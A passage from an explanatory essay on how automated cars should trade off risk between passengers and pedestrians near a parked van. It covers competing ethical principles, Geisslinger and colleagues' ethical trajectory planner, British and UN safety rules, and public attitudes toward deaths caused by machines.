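A car that minimises total expected harm passes close, because 5 is less than 6. If every car follows this rule, the fewest people die. But the pedestrian then carries all the risk of a trip that benefits only the passenger.

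Someone who gives priority to whoever faces the greatest risk would swing out, since the largest individual risk falls from 5 to 3. This rule protects people from being sacrificed for a lower total risk. But applied strictly, it would also make a bus with 40 passengers swing out, lowering one person's risk by 2 while raising the total from 5 to 123.

A third position is to cap the risk that a car may impose on any one person. With a cap of 4 in a billion, the car has to swing out. The public can debate a cap more easily than a set of weights. But a cap doesn't make the car reduce risks already below it, and small risks add up. A child who encounters ten such cars a day could face up to 3,650 times the cap over a year.

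Finally, some would accept any system that is safer than human drivers, because people die in ordinary traffic while regulators wait for something better. By this standard, either path is good enough if a typical driver would impose a total risk of 20 in a billion beside the van. However, a system can halve total deaths and still kill more pedestrians. For example, human drivers might kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over a distance in which automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians.

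### A planner that combines the principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built several of these principles into one planner. It generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for each road user on each path. The risk is the highest value, at any moment along the path, of collision probability times expected harm. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the speeds, masses and angle of impact, and on whether the person is inside a vehicle. The researchers estimated harm from US crash data and deliberately left out age and gender.

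The planner discards paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is available. It ranks the rest by comfort, progress and a risk cost:

risk cost = w_B × B + w_E × E + w_M × M − w_B × R

B is the average risk per person and E is the average difference between two people's risks. M is the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. R reduces the weight of people responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. The w's are weights.

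The researchers ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users could not react to the car, and they gave the other principles equal weights. For comparison, they ran a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

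Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one. The car's risk rose by less than theirs fell. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more. The simulated crashes are weaker evidence, since total harm to people outside the car was similar with both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and to errors in the risk model.

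The equality term, E, can produce strange choices. If the pedestrian's risk is 5 and the passenger's is 0, B is 2.5 and E is 5, which total 7.5. If both risks are 5, B is 5 and E is 0, which total 5. With equal weights and everything else the same, the planner therefore prefers to endanger the passenger as well, although this doesn't help the pedestrian. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A small enough weight on E would avoid this result here.

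The responsibility term is also controversial. It is meant partly to discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars knowing that the cars will stop. But it could have reduced the weight given to the woman Uber's test car killed in Tempe, because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a car cannot tell a careless pedestrian from someone running for their life. They never let responsibility reduce the weight given to a person to zero.

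The planner's main gap in the parked van case is that it adds up risks only for road users it has detected. It therefore gives no weight to a pedestrian hidden behind the van, whichever principle the designers favour.

### What the law asks for

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and making roads safer with them than without them. In its June 2026 draft, the Department for Transport sets the standard at being as safe as such drivers. It considers this a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted people. The department rejects a stricter standard, arguing that nobody has defined one and that it would delay the safety benefits.

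The draft has no numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one. Instead, it lists ten behavioural principles, such as predicting hazards and adapting to road conditions. An examiner can apply these without waiting for a collision, by checking whether the car slows down near a parked van. But the draft doesn't specify how much the car should slow down, or how unlikely a pedestrian has to be before the car may keep its speed.

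Principle 6 comes closest to a rule for sharing risk. It says cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which would count against a system that protected occupants by endangering pedestrians. Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at the firm Stewarts, want stronger wording. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, they say that cars should have to take active steps to minimise risk, whereas the draft says only that cars should seek to minimise it.

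The principles are not yet in force. techUK, the British technology trade association, says in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department still has to analyse the responses and Parliament has to approve the final text. Meanwhile, companies that want to join Britain's driverless pilot scheme must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*.

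The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no "unreasonable risk", and UN News (2026) adds that the systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers do so with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft of the accompanying global technical regulation uses this approach instead of a single performance threshold.

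The UN rules also address excess caution, so a car that slowed to a crawl at every van might not comply. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a May 2026 proposal to revise the guidance on "unreasonable disruption to traffic".

In the United States, the global technical regulation will bind manufacturers only if the government writes it into federal rules. Existing law lets NHTSA order a recall when a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and its Santa Monica inquiry examines whether the car showed "appropriate caution". Like the British and UN standards, these phrases do not specify how much weight a small chance of death should get. A manufacturer could try to justify a collision penalty, a risk measure or a speed limit under any of them.

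### How people judge deaths caused by machines

People seem to hold machines to a higher standard than human drivers. In *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024), the anthropologist Melissa Cefkin says that we excuse individuals who cause accidents as "only human" but won't be as forgiving of a company, and probably shouldn't be.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided whatever incident they were discussing, and most rejected the average driver as a standard. One participant disagreed, arguing that automated cars deserve some of the leniency we give to people, because nobody would ban every driver after one accident. The workshops were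 not designed to measure national opinion.

Statistics have a mixed effect on these judgements. Casualty figures mostly reinforced what workshop participants already believed. Those who thought most drivers were careful found the number of deaths and serious injuries proportionate to the amount of driving, and the others found it high. But in a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, support for automated vehicles rose from under 50% to nearly 75% when people heard that the vehicles could reduce deaths and serious injuries, according to DWF's *Is public confidence slowing the development of self driving cars* (2025). Supporting a technology because it may save lives is different from forgiving a particular death, so we can't tell from the survey how people would react after one.

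A company may deserve harsher judgment than a driver because it chooses its trade-offs in advance and profits from them, and because one mistake can affect every car in its fleet. To reflect this, a company could give a death caused by its own cars ten times the official value. Its cars would then slow down for five seconds at a risk of about one in 4.5 billion, close to the rough average for a parked vehicle. But if enough passengers went back to human drivers because of the delays, more people would die, and the company would not be blamed for those deaths.

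Workshop participants wanted the government to set the safety standard, and they distrusted companies that assess themselves. Shai Shalev-Shwartz of Mobileye also wants regulators to decide how cars should drive in their cities. But Berk reports that Mobileye's software can make a sports car drive more aggressively than a minivan, so a pedestrian's risk could depend on which car the passenger bought. Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to agree on the weights in their planner, but they also suggest letting users choose some of the weights. They note that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them at everyone else's expense, so the two proposals seem hard to reconcile.
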